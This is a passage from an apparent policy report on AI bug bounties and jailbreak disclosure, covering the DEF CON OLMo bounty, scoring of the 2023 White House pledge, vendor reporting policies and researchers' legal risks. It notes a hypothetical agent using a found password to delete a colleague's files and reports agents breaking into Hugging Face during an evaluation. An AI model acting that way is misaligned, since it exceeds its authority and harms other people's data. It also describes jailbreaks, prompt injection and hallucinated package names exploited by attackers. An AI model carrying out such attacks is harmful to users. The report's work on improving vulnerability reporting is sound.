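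### Problems without a single fix

OpenAI's main argument in 2023 was that engineers cannot fix model safety problems directly. According to Piao and colleagues, Google says that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". An ordinary vulnerability is usually an error in the code. To deal with a flaw in a model, Cattell and colleagues explain, developers may have to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. A team that normally patches software may be unable to do any of these things.

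This is the companies' best argument against paying for a general tendency, such as giving overconfident medical advice. But it doesn't explain where they draw the line, because they pay for other problems that nobody knows how to fix completely. Google wrote in a post about its office software's defenses that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Yet data theft and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection are among the main subjects of its AI bounty, according to Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*.

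Google could reply that it can at least fix the consequences of an injection. If an assistant leaks data by loading an image from an attacker's website, engineers can stop it from loading such images, whatever its instructions. With a jailbreak, the answer itself is the harm. But a company can also block that answer before it reaches the user, as Anthropic's classifiers do, so in both cases the fix lies in the system around the model.

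A bounty in August 2024 shows how reports can lead to such a fix. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day event at the DEF CON hacker conference that paid people for finding flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened the conversations for harmful content. While reviewing the reports, the organizers discovered that the combined system was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged something, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal, which made jailbreaks easier. Each report looked like one more bad answer, but reviewing them led the organizers to a configuration problem of the kind engineers can correct.

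Developers can also fall behind known practice. In its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI says models should at least have the defenses already widespread in the industry, so that popular jailbreak techniques and easily discovered combinations of them fail. FAR.AI warns that a model can meet this minimum standard and still be insecure, since the standard leaves out some methods and kinds of harm. But a company has a specific problem to fix when it receives a report that a well-known jailbreak still works on its model, even if it cannot prevent every future jailbreak.

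Resilient Cyber argues that the lack of a complete fix is a reason to improve reporting. If a class of problem will never go away, organizations need a common severity scale to decide what to deal with first.

Repairs to models are less durable than most software patches, however. Cattell and colleagues note that a problem solved in one version may return in a later one, and that outsiders often cannot tell which version of an online model they are using. They suggest that developers keep the evidence from accepted reports and use it to retest their models periodically. Piao and colleagues are more skeptical, comparing the cycle of attacks and improved safeguards to an old habit of the software industry, which the security engineer Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". Bounties can improve safeguards, but they can also make developers more comfortable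 releasing a product that was never secure.

### The supply of reports

The DEF CON event also tested offering people money for jailbreaks. The organizers told participants that a flaw had to be significant and supported by the evidence, and that the behavior had to conflict with the model's documentation. The 495 participants prepared 200 reports.

Many of the reports began with single prompts that had produced a harmful answer. During the first day, the organizers introduced $50 rewards for interesting examples of this kind and $500 rewards for evidence of systematic failure. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks, because they could mass-produce them. At the end of that day, McGregor and colleagues stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and paid $500 only for demonstrations of a more general failure.

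One security engineer was frustrated at first that the judges would not accept single prompts as sufficient evidence. The $50 rewards helped him, and he kept going even though he was frustrated again when jailbreaks no longer qualified for them. He developed his single prompts into systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350 in total, including several $500 rewards and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that companies recognize single examples in some way but limit how many they pay for.

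The organizers paid out $7,400 of their $10,000 budget, so the many jailbreaks did not exhaust even a small prize fund once the rules changed. This is limited evidence, since a program for ChatGPT would run all year and attract far more people. But paying for methods should also work on a larger scale, because a hundred prompts that use the same trick would earn only one reward. The universal jailbreak bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same principle.

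Reading the reports takes more effort than paying for them. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. They sent most submissions back at the first stage, usually because they described another example of a known failure.

### Disagreement about harm

Piao and colleagues quote Amazon as saying that some reports of bad output may only be "about responsible AI usage", with "no clear application security impact". Google, as quoted by SecurityWeek, does not consider a vulnerability reward program "the right format" for content issues.

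The judges at DEF CON struggled to decide whether a model's misbehavior counted as a vulnerability. Whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user had asked. Some depictions of religious figures are illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. The judges consulted legal experts, and at times had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. They suspect they coped partly because the participants had similar backgrounds and sent in similar reports. A program open to teachers, nurses and accountants would need judges with a wider range of expertise.

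Bias is especially hard to judge. Cattell and colleagues warn that a report of bias can be biased if the reporter chose convenient examples. A company can also reject a sound report by citing statistics that outsiders can't check. They propose an independent panel to hear appeals and, where necessary, examine the company's confidential data. The company would no longer have the final decision, which they acknowledge departs significantly from how vendors assign CVE numbers.

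But security programs also rely on judgment. According to studies that Piao and colleagues cite, disputes over severity regularly frustrate people who hunt for ordinary bugs. Google's abuse program asks its panel to estimate both the probability of an attack and its effect on users. A company that can make such estimates for fake reviews can probably learn to make them for at least some kinds of dangerous output.

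McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organization unable to judge reports about a particular use of its model should consider forbidding that use. This would be very restrictive for a general chatbot, which people ask about many subjects. It makes more sense as a condition on marketing. A company that promotes its chatbot as a source of health advice should have someone who can recognize bad health advice.

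The 2023 pledge also weakens the argument from definitions. The pledge names unsafe behaviors, so a company cannot set it aside by showing that an unsafe behavior is not a vulnerability. A company that took the pledge's other option, including AI systems in its existing bug bounty program, may still have kept its word, but that doesn't show that rewards for reporting unsafe behavior would be impractical.

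### Five hard cases

The definitions give different answers for some of the failures that worry people most.

| Case | Security vulnerability | Flaw under Cattell and colleagues' definition | Flaw under Longpre and colleagues' definition | Substantial harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak for weapons information | Not under most companies' rules | If the developer claims to block such answers | Yes | If the information works and is hard to find elsewhere |
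| Invented software package name | Disputed | If the error goes beyond the stated limits | Yes, if it puts users at risk | If someone exploits the name |
| Discriminatory output | No | If it breaks a stated promise | Yes | Often, across many users |
| Encouragement of self-harm | No | If the developer rules it out | Yes | Yes, even if rare |
| Agent that exceeds its authority with no attacker | Disputed | Yes, unless the developer disclaims it | Yes | Depends on what the agent does |

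Under Cattell and colleagues' definition, whether a universal jailbreak for weapons information counts as a flaw depends on what the developer promised. A chatbot with advertised safeguards has a flaw if a jailbreak gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the same model were released for download with a card stating that it has no protections, the same behavior would not count as a flaw, even though the danger to the public would be at least as great.

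The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* makes a related distinction by asking a dangerous question plainly, then asking it again in a disguised form to test whether the model's behavior gets worse. A model that answers the plain question has the more serious problem, but nobody needs a jailbreak to expose it. A bounty that pays only for jailbreaks might therefore not pay the person who reports it.

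Programmers often build software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download by name. If a coding assistant recommends a package that does not exist, it has made a false statement in one user's session, and the user gets an error message. But if the model tends to invent the same name for many people, an attacker can register that name and fill the package with malicious code. The next programmer who follows the advice installs it.

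The model did not change between the first programmer and the second. The invented name was a hazard from the start, became exploitable once an outsider could predict it, and led to an incident when someone installed the package. A company that rejects every report of a false statement as a content issue will turn this one away when the problem is easiest to fix. The assistant could check that each package exists before recommending it, but this check stops helping once an attacker has registered the name. A sensible bounty would require the researcher to show that the model repeats the name, since a name invented only once is of little use to an attacker.

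Invented facts can also cause harm without an attacker. McGregor and colleagues cite two incidents in which lawyers submitted court documents containing case law that chatbots had made up. They ask whether such cases fall within the known error rate or indicate a deeper problem. At DEF CON, a participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, although its model card could be read as supporting that use. The organizers then changed the card to rule out legal advice. This removed the flaw under Cattell and colleagues' definition, but OLMo still gave the same answers. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to protect responsible users, but it will not protect people who never read the card, who are probably the majority.

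**Discriminatory output.** A single answer rarely proves discrimination. Cattell and colleagues imagine, among other promises, that an image generator will show members of a profession in the same proportions as in the US population. Suppose a developer promises that 40% of the doctors in its pictures will be women, and a researcher finds 20 in a sample of 100. If the promise were true, the count would typically differ from 40 by about five (√(100 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 4.9). A shortfall of 20 is about four times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

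The researcher still has to show that the prompts were selected fairly. But the report is reproducible in every way that matters, even though nobody can predict what any one picture will show. A rule that requires one prompt to fail at least half the time would be the wrong test for such a report.

When a model encourages self-harm, the likely victim is the user. The argument about a user's own session is weak here because it assumes that users can look after their own interests. Microsoft lists output that "promotes, glorifies, or encourages" self-harm among the content issues it may investigate, but it gives such output no severity rating.

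A low failure rate can still mean many failures. If people had ten million conversations about self-harm with a chatbot in a year, and it encouraged self-harm in one out of every 100,000, that would be 100 conversations. A researcher might test the chatbot for weeks without seeing the failure. The evidence is more likely to come from the people it happened to, or from the developer's own monitoring.

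An agent that exceeds its authority is the hardest case to fit into the security definition. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to delete a colleague's files. The agent has crossed a boundary between two people and damaged data, as a break-in would. But no attacker exploited anything, and the user meant no harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

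The security definition can cover this case if the agent is treated as the attacker. The colleague's system then had a vulnerability, because a password was left where an agent could find it. But this puts the burden on the colleague, who can hide the password, when only the developer can do much about an agent that uses whatever passwords it finds. The flaw definitions fit the case more easily because they don't require an attacker. Longpre and colleagues' question about bad intent is also useful here, because a malicious user could well exploit an agent that oversteps its authority by accident.

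### Recognition, reporting and payment

Companies tend to treat three decisions as one: whether a behavior is a flaw, whether outsiders should have a channel for reporting it, and whether to pay them. When a company answers "this is not a vulnerability", researchers need to know which of three things it may mean: that nothing is wrong, that another team handles the problem, or that the company will not pay for the report.

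Google's position looks more reasonable once these decisions are separated. The company does not deny that alignment issues matter, and it has an unpaid channel for reporting them, though that channel may not be good enough. A feedback button works well for reporting one bad answer but poorly for submitting 500 pictures and a statistical analysis. Someone with that kind of evidence needs a channel that accepts attachments, reaches a person with the right expertise and leads to a reply.

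There is a much stronger case for providing a proper channel for reporting model misbehavior than for paying everyone who uses it. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving the vendors they studied. The database they used relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overrepresents newsworthy problems. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these issues through dedicated reporting mechanisms and share data with outside researchers, but they do not argue that bounty programs should accept all of them.

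Payment makes the most sense when the company would not get the report without it. A universal jailbreak takes skill and many hours to find, and the finder might sell or publish it instead of reporting it. A reproducible case of an agent overstepping its authority also takes careful work to document, and a company can check it in a test environment. Companies could limit rewards for invented package names to those that a model repeats often enough for an attacker to exploit.

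Research grants or contests suit discrimination better than bounties do, because demonstrating it requires collecting a fair sample, and the company can agree on the method beforehand. A reward for examples of a model encouraging self-harm would mostly attract people pretending to be in distress. Their tests may be useful, but a company can commission such tests from specialists. Users and families who encounter real cases have enough reason to report them without a reward, and they need a quick response from someone who can act.

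## Did the signatories keep the pledge?

By the end of 2024, eight of the 16 signatories had published evidence of a bounty that covered their AI systems, which is enough to keep the pledge if it is read narrowly. Only Anthropic clearly offered money for reports of unsafe model behavior. OpenAI began to do so in 2025, while Google and Meta still excluded jailbreaks from their programs in August 2026.

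### Eleven points out of 32

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores every signatory on each. The researchers relied on what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

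Two indicators cover the fourth commitment. A company earned one point for establishing bounties, contests or prizes for weaknesses in its AI, and another for including AI systems in a bug bounty program it already ran. The 16 companies could therefore earn 32 points. Three companies earned both points, five earned one, and eight earned none:

(3 × 2) + (5 × 1) = 11

11 ÷ 32 ≈ 34.4%

| Company | Points | Wang and colleagues' reason |
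|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | Invitation-only bounty for model safety issues, with a later extension to universal jailbreaks |
| Microsoft | 2 | New AI bounty under the terms of its existing programs |
| OpenAI | 2 | Bug bounty that, in their account, includes "model issues" |
| Adobe | 1 | Existing bounty now includes the image generator Firefly and Content Credentials, a system for labeling the origin of images |
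| Amazon | 1 | Existing program accepts reports about generative AI |
| Google | 1 | Existing bounty now includes attacks on generative AI |
| Inflection | 1 | Closed pilot bounty for invited researchers |
| Meta | 1 | Existing bounty for privacy and security issues includes its language models |
| Apple | 0 | Existing bounty covers its cloud computing system for AI but not the AI itself |
| Cohere | 0 | Invitation-only bounty with too little public information to judge |
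| Palantir | 0 | Existing bounties do not mention AI |
| Salesforce | 0 | Existing bounty does not specify that it covers AI systems |
| Scale AI | 0 | Prize pool for a project that does not reward reports of weaknesses |
| IBM, Nvidia, Stability AI | 0 | No relevant evidence |

Of the eight commitments, only the protection of model weights had a lower average score than bug bounties. Wang and colleagues found the low scores for bounties especially surprising, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has good reason to advertise its program.

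The companies that signed first did far better than the rest. The seven that signed in July 2023 earned ten of a possible 14 points, and each earned at least one. The eight that joined in September earned one of 16, which went to Adobe. Apple earned none, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group did better than the September group because its business practices fitted the commitments better. Lack of time doesn't explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, and company size doesn't explain it well, since the September group included IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, which are all large.

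### One promise, two points

The fourth commitment lets a company either start a new bounty or add to an existing one, but Wang and colleagues give full marks only to a company that does both. A company that kept the promise by adding its AI products to an existing bounty scores 50%, or one point out of two. If one point counts as keeping the promise, eight of the 16 companies kept it.

The second point could also be arbitrary. Google and Microsoft extended their bounties to AI in much the same way. Google received only one point because it had not established a new bounty. Microsoft received one point for launching an AI bounty and another because that bounty follows the terms of its older programs.

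OpenAI's full marks on the bounty indicators are harder to defend. It met 25 of the 30 indicators overall, the most of any company, and neither bounty indicator is among the five that Wang and colleagues list as missed. They credit OpenAI with expanding its bounty to include model issues. But the program excluded the content of the models' responses, and OpenAI paid nothing for reports of safety problems. Wang and colleagues may have been thinking of security flaws such as ways to query private models, which the bounty did cover. Even so, their own criterion for a new bounty requires it to encourage reports of "model vulnerabilities and safety issues". Giving OpenAI and Microsoft one point each would have been fairer and would have lowered the average to 9 ÷ 32, or 28.1%.

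In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged the same OpenAI program more harshly, listing its exclusion of model issues among the companies' failures. Stein-Perlman also conceded that the pledge's wording was so vague that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". By that reading, OpenAI would arguably comply, as would Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose programs the article describes as technically meeting the commitment.

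The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, checked specifically whether companies reward people for finding flaws in models. Its *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists a one-off OpenAI program from December 2024 that let safety researchers apply for early access to new models. OpenAI had announced no payments for the program.

The share of companies that kept the promise therefore depends heavily on the standard.

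| Standard | Signatories that met it by the end of 2024 | Share of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of Wang and colleagues' two points | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 50% |
| Both points | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | 19% |
| Clear evidence of rewards for unsafe model behavior | Anthropic | 6% |

Adobe and Inflection might also belong in the last row. Wang and colleagues' evidence shows that Adobe's bounty included its image generator and that Inflection invited researchers to find vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show whether either company would have paid for a report of harmful output.

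The 50% figure is the fairest measure of whether companies did what they literally promised, but the standard behind the 6% figure is closer to what most people would have expected from a pledge that mentions "unsafe behaviors". The Federation of American Scientists seems to have applied something like that stricter standard when it wrote, almost a year after the pledge, that few signatories had lived up to this commitment. It proposed that Congress set up bug bounties for AI safety through the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

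### Programs that outsiders cannot see

Wang and colleagues may also have scored some companies too low, because a company could keep its promise by running a private bounty and still score zero. In their survey of 264 AI vendors, Piao and colleagues found ten that run private bounties whose scope only invited researchers can see.

Wang and colleagues gave Inflection a point for its closed pilot but gave Cohere none for its invitation-only program on Bugcrowd, because the public description had too little detail. A point for Cohere would raise the average to 12 ÷ 32, or 37.5%. In the extreme case that all eight companies with no points had secretly run one qualifying program each, the average would be 19 ÷ 32, or about 59%.

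A company is unlikely to keep a bug bounty entirely secret. It might reasonably hide the details of how it guards its model weights, because attackers could use them. It gains much less by hiding a bounty, and it loses reports from everyone it did not think to invite. A lack of public evidence is therefore a stronger sign of absence for bounties than for most security measures.

Salesforce received no points, although it cited its bug bounty as evidence that it had kept the commitment. Wang and colleagues rejected the claim because the company had not specified that its AI systems were in scope. Their scoring of Palantir is more doubtful. They gave it full marks for protecting model weights because they do not regard it as a developer of frontier models, but they made no such allowance for bounties. A company that builds on other developers' models can still invite reports about its own product,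 but the pledge applies only to sufficiently powerful new models, and Palantir may not have had any.

Nvidia's zero needs a different explanation, because its reporting channel worked very well. Jones read companies' procedures and sent them test reports for *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?* (2024). The standard also drew on companies' commitments to the British government, which defined a "model vulnerability" broadly enough to include jailbreaks, bias and general performance problems. Nvidia and Google got perfect scores, and Jones described Nvidia's contact point for such reports as exceptionally clear.

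Jones checked whether a report would reach someone, while Wang and colleagues checked for rewards and found none at Nvidia. Nvidia had therefore kept the looser promise in the White House fact sheet, but not the one in the full text.

Most companies did badly on Jones's test too. A company that just listed an email address and answered its messages would have ranked in the top five. Jones found every company's press contact within minutes, which suggests that the companies could maintain a public contact when they had a commercial reason to. Companies that handled security and model reports through one procedure scored better than those that used separate ones. This is some evidence for Microsoft's approach of receiving both through one portal, even if Microsoft pays only for security reports.

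### The rest of the industry

The signatories look better when compared with other companies that sell AI. Piao and colleagues took their 264 vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner, so the sample includes sellers of coding assistants, customer-service chatbots and data tools as well as model developers. They found that 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure program, 8% offered only a contact address and 36% had no public channel.

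Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI issues in their policies. Of the model providers, 48% mentioned AI and 8% had no reporting channel, while 68% of the companies selling data science and machine learning platforms had none. Piao and colleagues suggest that these platforms may be harder for outsiders to reach and attack than a public chatbot.

The policies that did mention AI varied widely in how they treated different issues. The counts below show how many times policies listed each issue as in or out of scope.

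| Issue | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (theft) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Policies accepted reports of prompt injection in 10 of 14 cases, but jailbreaks in only 3 of 11 and hallucinations in 1 of 7. Google and Microsoft make the same distinction between security and content.

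Ten of the 22 accept reports of harmful output, which is surprisingly many, probably in part because the category also includes insecure output. For instance, if an application passes a model's text to another program without checking it, an attacker may be able to make that program run hostile code. A company can accept reports of that kind and still reject reports about a chatbot that encourages self-harm. According to Piao and colleagues, just 5% of all the vendors treat content safety issues as in scope.

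Companies that accept reports of AI vulnerabilities generally pay at least as much for them as for conventional ones. Of the 33 bounties Piao and colleagues found with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities, 20 paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, 9 paid more than for most conventional ones of comparable severity, and 4 paid less. No company's highest AI reward exceeded its highest conventional one.

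### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 "proactive" because their policies explain how to report AI issues. Another 115 are "silent", meaning they accept vulnerability reports but their policies don't address AI. The other 103 are "restrictive".

The label "restrictive" can mislead, because 96 of the 103 vendors it covers have no reporting channel of any kind. Only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI. The travel site Tripadvisor, for example, declares attacks on its AI systems ineligible. A young company that never set up a security mailbox has a different problem, which it could fix quickly.

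A vendor may accept reports of AI vulnerabilities even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy but had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Of the vendors with such policies, 49 host them on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, where the submission form offers AI categories. A researcher can select one of these categories but cannot know in advance whether the company will accept the report.

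Companies in the proactive group range from enthusiastic to politely evasive. The group includes nine "active supporters", among them Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, which explain in detail what they want and why they exclude the rest. It also includes two other travel companies, Skyscanner and Priceline. Skyscanner gives researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias, and Priceline considers AI vulnerabilities case by case. This may be easier for travel companies than for OpenAI or Google, because a chatbot that books hotels has a narrow job and staff can tell when it does it badly.

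Another 29 proactive vendors add AI products or vulnerability types to the lists in their existing policies. The last eight say that AI issues do not belong in their vulnerability programs and offer an unpaid alternative, such as a form or an email address. OpenAI was one of these eight in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the full marks Wang and colleagues gave it.

### Other signatories since 2024

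Piao and colleagues' survey also covers several signatories that had earlier scored poorly or run less prominent programs. In 2025 they placed Adobe, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among the 29 vendors that add AI to existing lists. None of these vendors had a separate AI program or AI prices.

Apple and Nvidia scored zero at the end of 2024, and their appearance on Piao and colleagues' list doesn't show that they had since begun to reward AI reports, because the two studies measured different things. Piao and colleagues included vendors that list AI vulnerabilities only to exclude them, and they didn't require a vendor to pay.

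Amazon accepted reports about generative AI through its program but took a narrow view of them. Its policy describes generated content as "susceptible to solicitation and social engineering", which treats a jailbreak much like a con artist talking an employee into breaking the rules. Most companies want to know when an employee has been tricked this way, even if no software is at fault.

Cohere, like OpenAI, sent reports of AI issues to a separate channel that paid no rewards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's bounty covered its language models, but only for privacy and security issues. For example, a researcher could report a way to extract private text from a model's training data, but not a way to get instructions for a weapon.

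The other six companies with little or nothing to show in 2024 were IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Piao and colleagues' examples include none of them. Inflection's single point was based on a pilot, which is poor evidence of a lasting program.

### What policies accept and what goes wrong

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents involving the vendors, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, and misinformation 15%. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft devoted a lot of attention to model theft and adversarial examples, but these subjects accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

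The mismatch also appears at individual companies. OpenAI accounted for 26% of company mentions in misinformation incidents, more than any other vendor, but its bounty excluded such problems. Google appeared most often in discrimination cases, at 23%. These shares probably reflect how many people use the companies' products as much as how badly the products behave.

Some mismatch is to be expected, because the press seldom hears about security flaws that companies quietly fix, and a bounty that works well will prevent some incidents that would otherwise enter the database. Few reports of stolen models might mean that companies were right to pay attention to theft. The counts also don't measure severity, and one stolen frontier model could matter more than a hundred offensive answers.

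These points better explain why model theft is rare in the database than why content problems are so common there. A reporting channel might have given the companies earlier notice of some content incidents, though it would not have prevented them all.

Companies were also slow to accept reports of well-known attacks. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor stated that such attacks were in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which people discussed widely on social media after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

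### The position in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies, four of which are covered by the pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed it themselves, and Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which also signed. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ and Meta a D+. This grade combines six indicators, so it is a poor guide to a company's bounties. Google DeepMind got the same grade as Anthropic even though, of the two, only Anthropic pays for jailbreaks.

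In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind and Meta explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their programs. Both writers have a stake in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and been frustrated by the response.

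In a test of Google's feedback system for content issues, a user could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but Google did not acknowledge the report or let the user follow its progress. A separate form for legal complaints warns that Google may take no action. Neither route has a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak, which is the most useful part of a report for anyone fixing the problem.

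In October 2025, Barton-Cooper also tested a plain email address by using it to report a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), which is not a signatory. The report included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who are not accepted into a bounty, or who refuse to sign its non-disclosure agreement, have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic is partly an exception, since its public policy gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks. But after the experience with xAI, a researcher might not trust an address alone, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have often needed personal contacts to get developers' attention.

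By the strictest standard used for 2024, the number of signatories with clear evidence of rewards has risen from one to two, with the addition of OpenAI for its biology and safety bounties. Google and Meta helped pay for Gray Swan's 2026 contest, but it doesn't give people a permanent way to report what they find in the companies' own products.

### Did the pledge cause the programs?

OpenAI opened its bug bounty three months before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused it. The best evidence that the pledge had an effect comes from Google, which presented its 2023 criteria for AI reports as part of its work on the commitments. But Google also had commercial reasons to extend its bounty. Anthropic described its 2024 jailbreak bounty as in line with the commitments, which is weaker than saying the commitments led to it.

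Few other companies mention the pledge in their policies. Piao and colleagues found three active supporters that say they follow frameworks such as the White House commitments or a G7 code of conduct.

The timing of AI-related policy changes across the industry suggests a cause broader than the pledge. Piao and colleagues traced 205 such changes by 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025. Three vendors made changes in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in 2025 by August. The pledge has only 16 signatories, so at least 30 of the 46 vendors had not signed it. Most of the companies that signed in September 2023 had no visible AI bounty 15 months later.

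ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the trend. Companies rushed to add language models to their products, researchers began to attack them, and security teams had to decide what to do with the reports. The pledge may still have helped, for example by giving staff at Google an argument for acting sooner, or by making AI bounties seem normal to companies that never signed. Measuring its effect would require knowing what the companies would have done without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they changed anything.

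More direct pressure seems to have had a clearer effect. In 2026 the US government reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for hacking. Anthropic then opened its program for reporting such jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected developers. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons still requires acceptance into the program and a non-disclosure agreement, although the potential harm is at least as serious.

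Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure explains the difference, not the severity of the risk. Anthropic may have had other reasons, since details of a hacking jailbreak are arguably safer to share than a way to get instructions for a biological weapon. But the threat of losing a product gave the company a much stronger incentive than a promise with no deadline. The new program pays nothing, so on its own it would not satisfy the fourth commitment.

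## What does the law protect and require?

A researcher who tests a chatbot without the developer's permission risks a lawsuit and, in some cases, prosecution, but more commonly loses the account. Some companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith, though many of these promises were written for ordinary security research. The law also requires little of the companies. New rules in the United States and Europe make developers report their own serious incidents, but none appears to make them pay outsiders who find flaws.

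### How testing a model can break the rules

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans people from accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding their authorized access. It is a criminal law that also lets companies sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warn that a developer could use the law against someone who accesses a model in an unintended way. They acknowledge that attacks on AI raise complicated legal questions.

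In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, holding that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. This reading helps someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account, since they only type prompts into an interface the company gave them. Someone who gets an agent to open another customer's files is in a weaker position, even if they meant to report the problem.

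According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI tried to have the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy defines this as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", done in a way designed to avoid harm. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The dispute over what counts as a vulnerability therefore affects researchers' legal protection as well as their rewards. For example, a researcher who shows that a hiring chatbot marks down women's applications has found a flaw, but perhaps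 not a security flaw. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software is usually copyrighted too, so security researchers have an exemption. Companies can sue under Section 1201, and a willful violation for private financial gain, which arguably includes seeking a bounty, can be a crime.

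A company's terms of use are the most direct obstacle. They normally require users to follow a usage policy that lists kinds of output users must not seek, so testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech may break the policy. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection and Meta, among others, prohibited many of the methods used in published jailbreak research. These five companies had promised the White House a few months earlier to encourage outsiders to find weaknesses.

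### Why an account ban can be enough

A company can close a researcher's account without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most of all. It repeatedly suspended the account of one of their co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, who had investigated whether Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images, and it gave no warning or justification. Without refunds, such suspensions can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

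A ban can also stop unrelated work, because researchers often depend on the same account for other studies. Some therefore choose less sensitive questions. Others prefer models they can download and run on their own computers, such as Llama 2, because nobody can cut off their access. But millions of people use closed products, so flaws in them may matter more.

It is hard to tell how much research this prevents. Longpre et al. drew on informal discussions with colleagues, which they acknowledge leaves out people too worried to start. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. More than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed an open letter saying that independent researchers feared legal risks. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection of such research, cited the letter as evidence of harm. It added that the US Copyright Office had not required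 lawsuits or cease-and-desist orders as proof in earlier cases, which suggests that the council had few to show. The fear seems real, but it probably comes more from uncertainty and account bans than from past lawsuits.

### Legal and technical safe harbors

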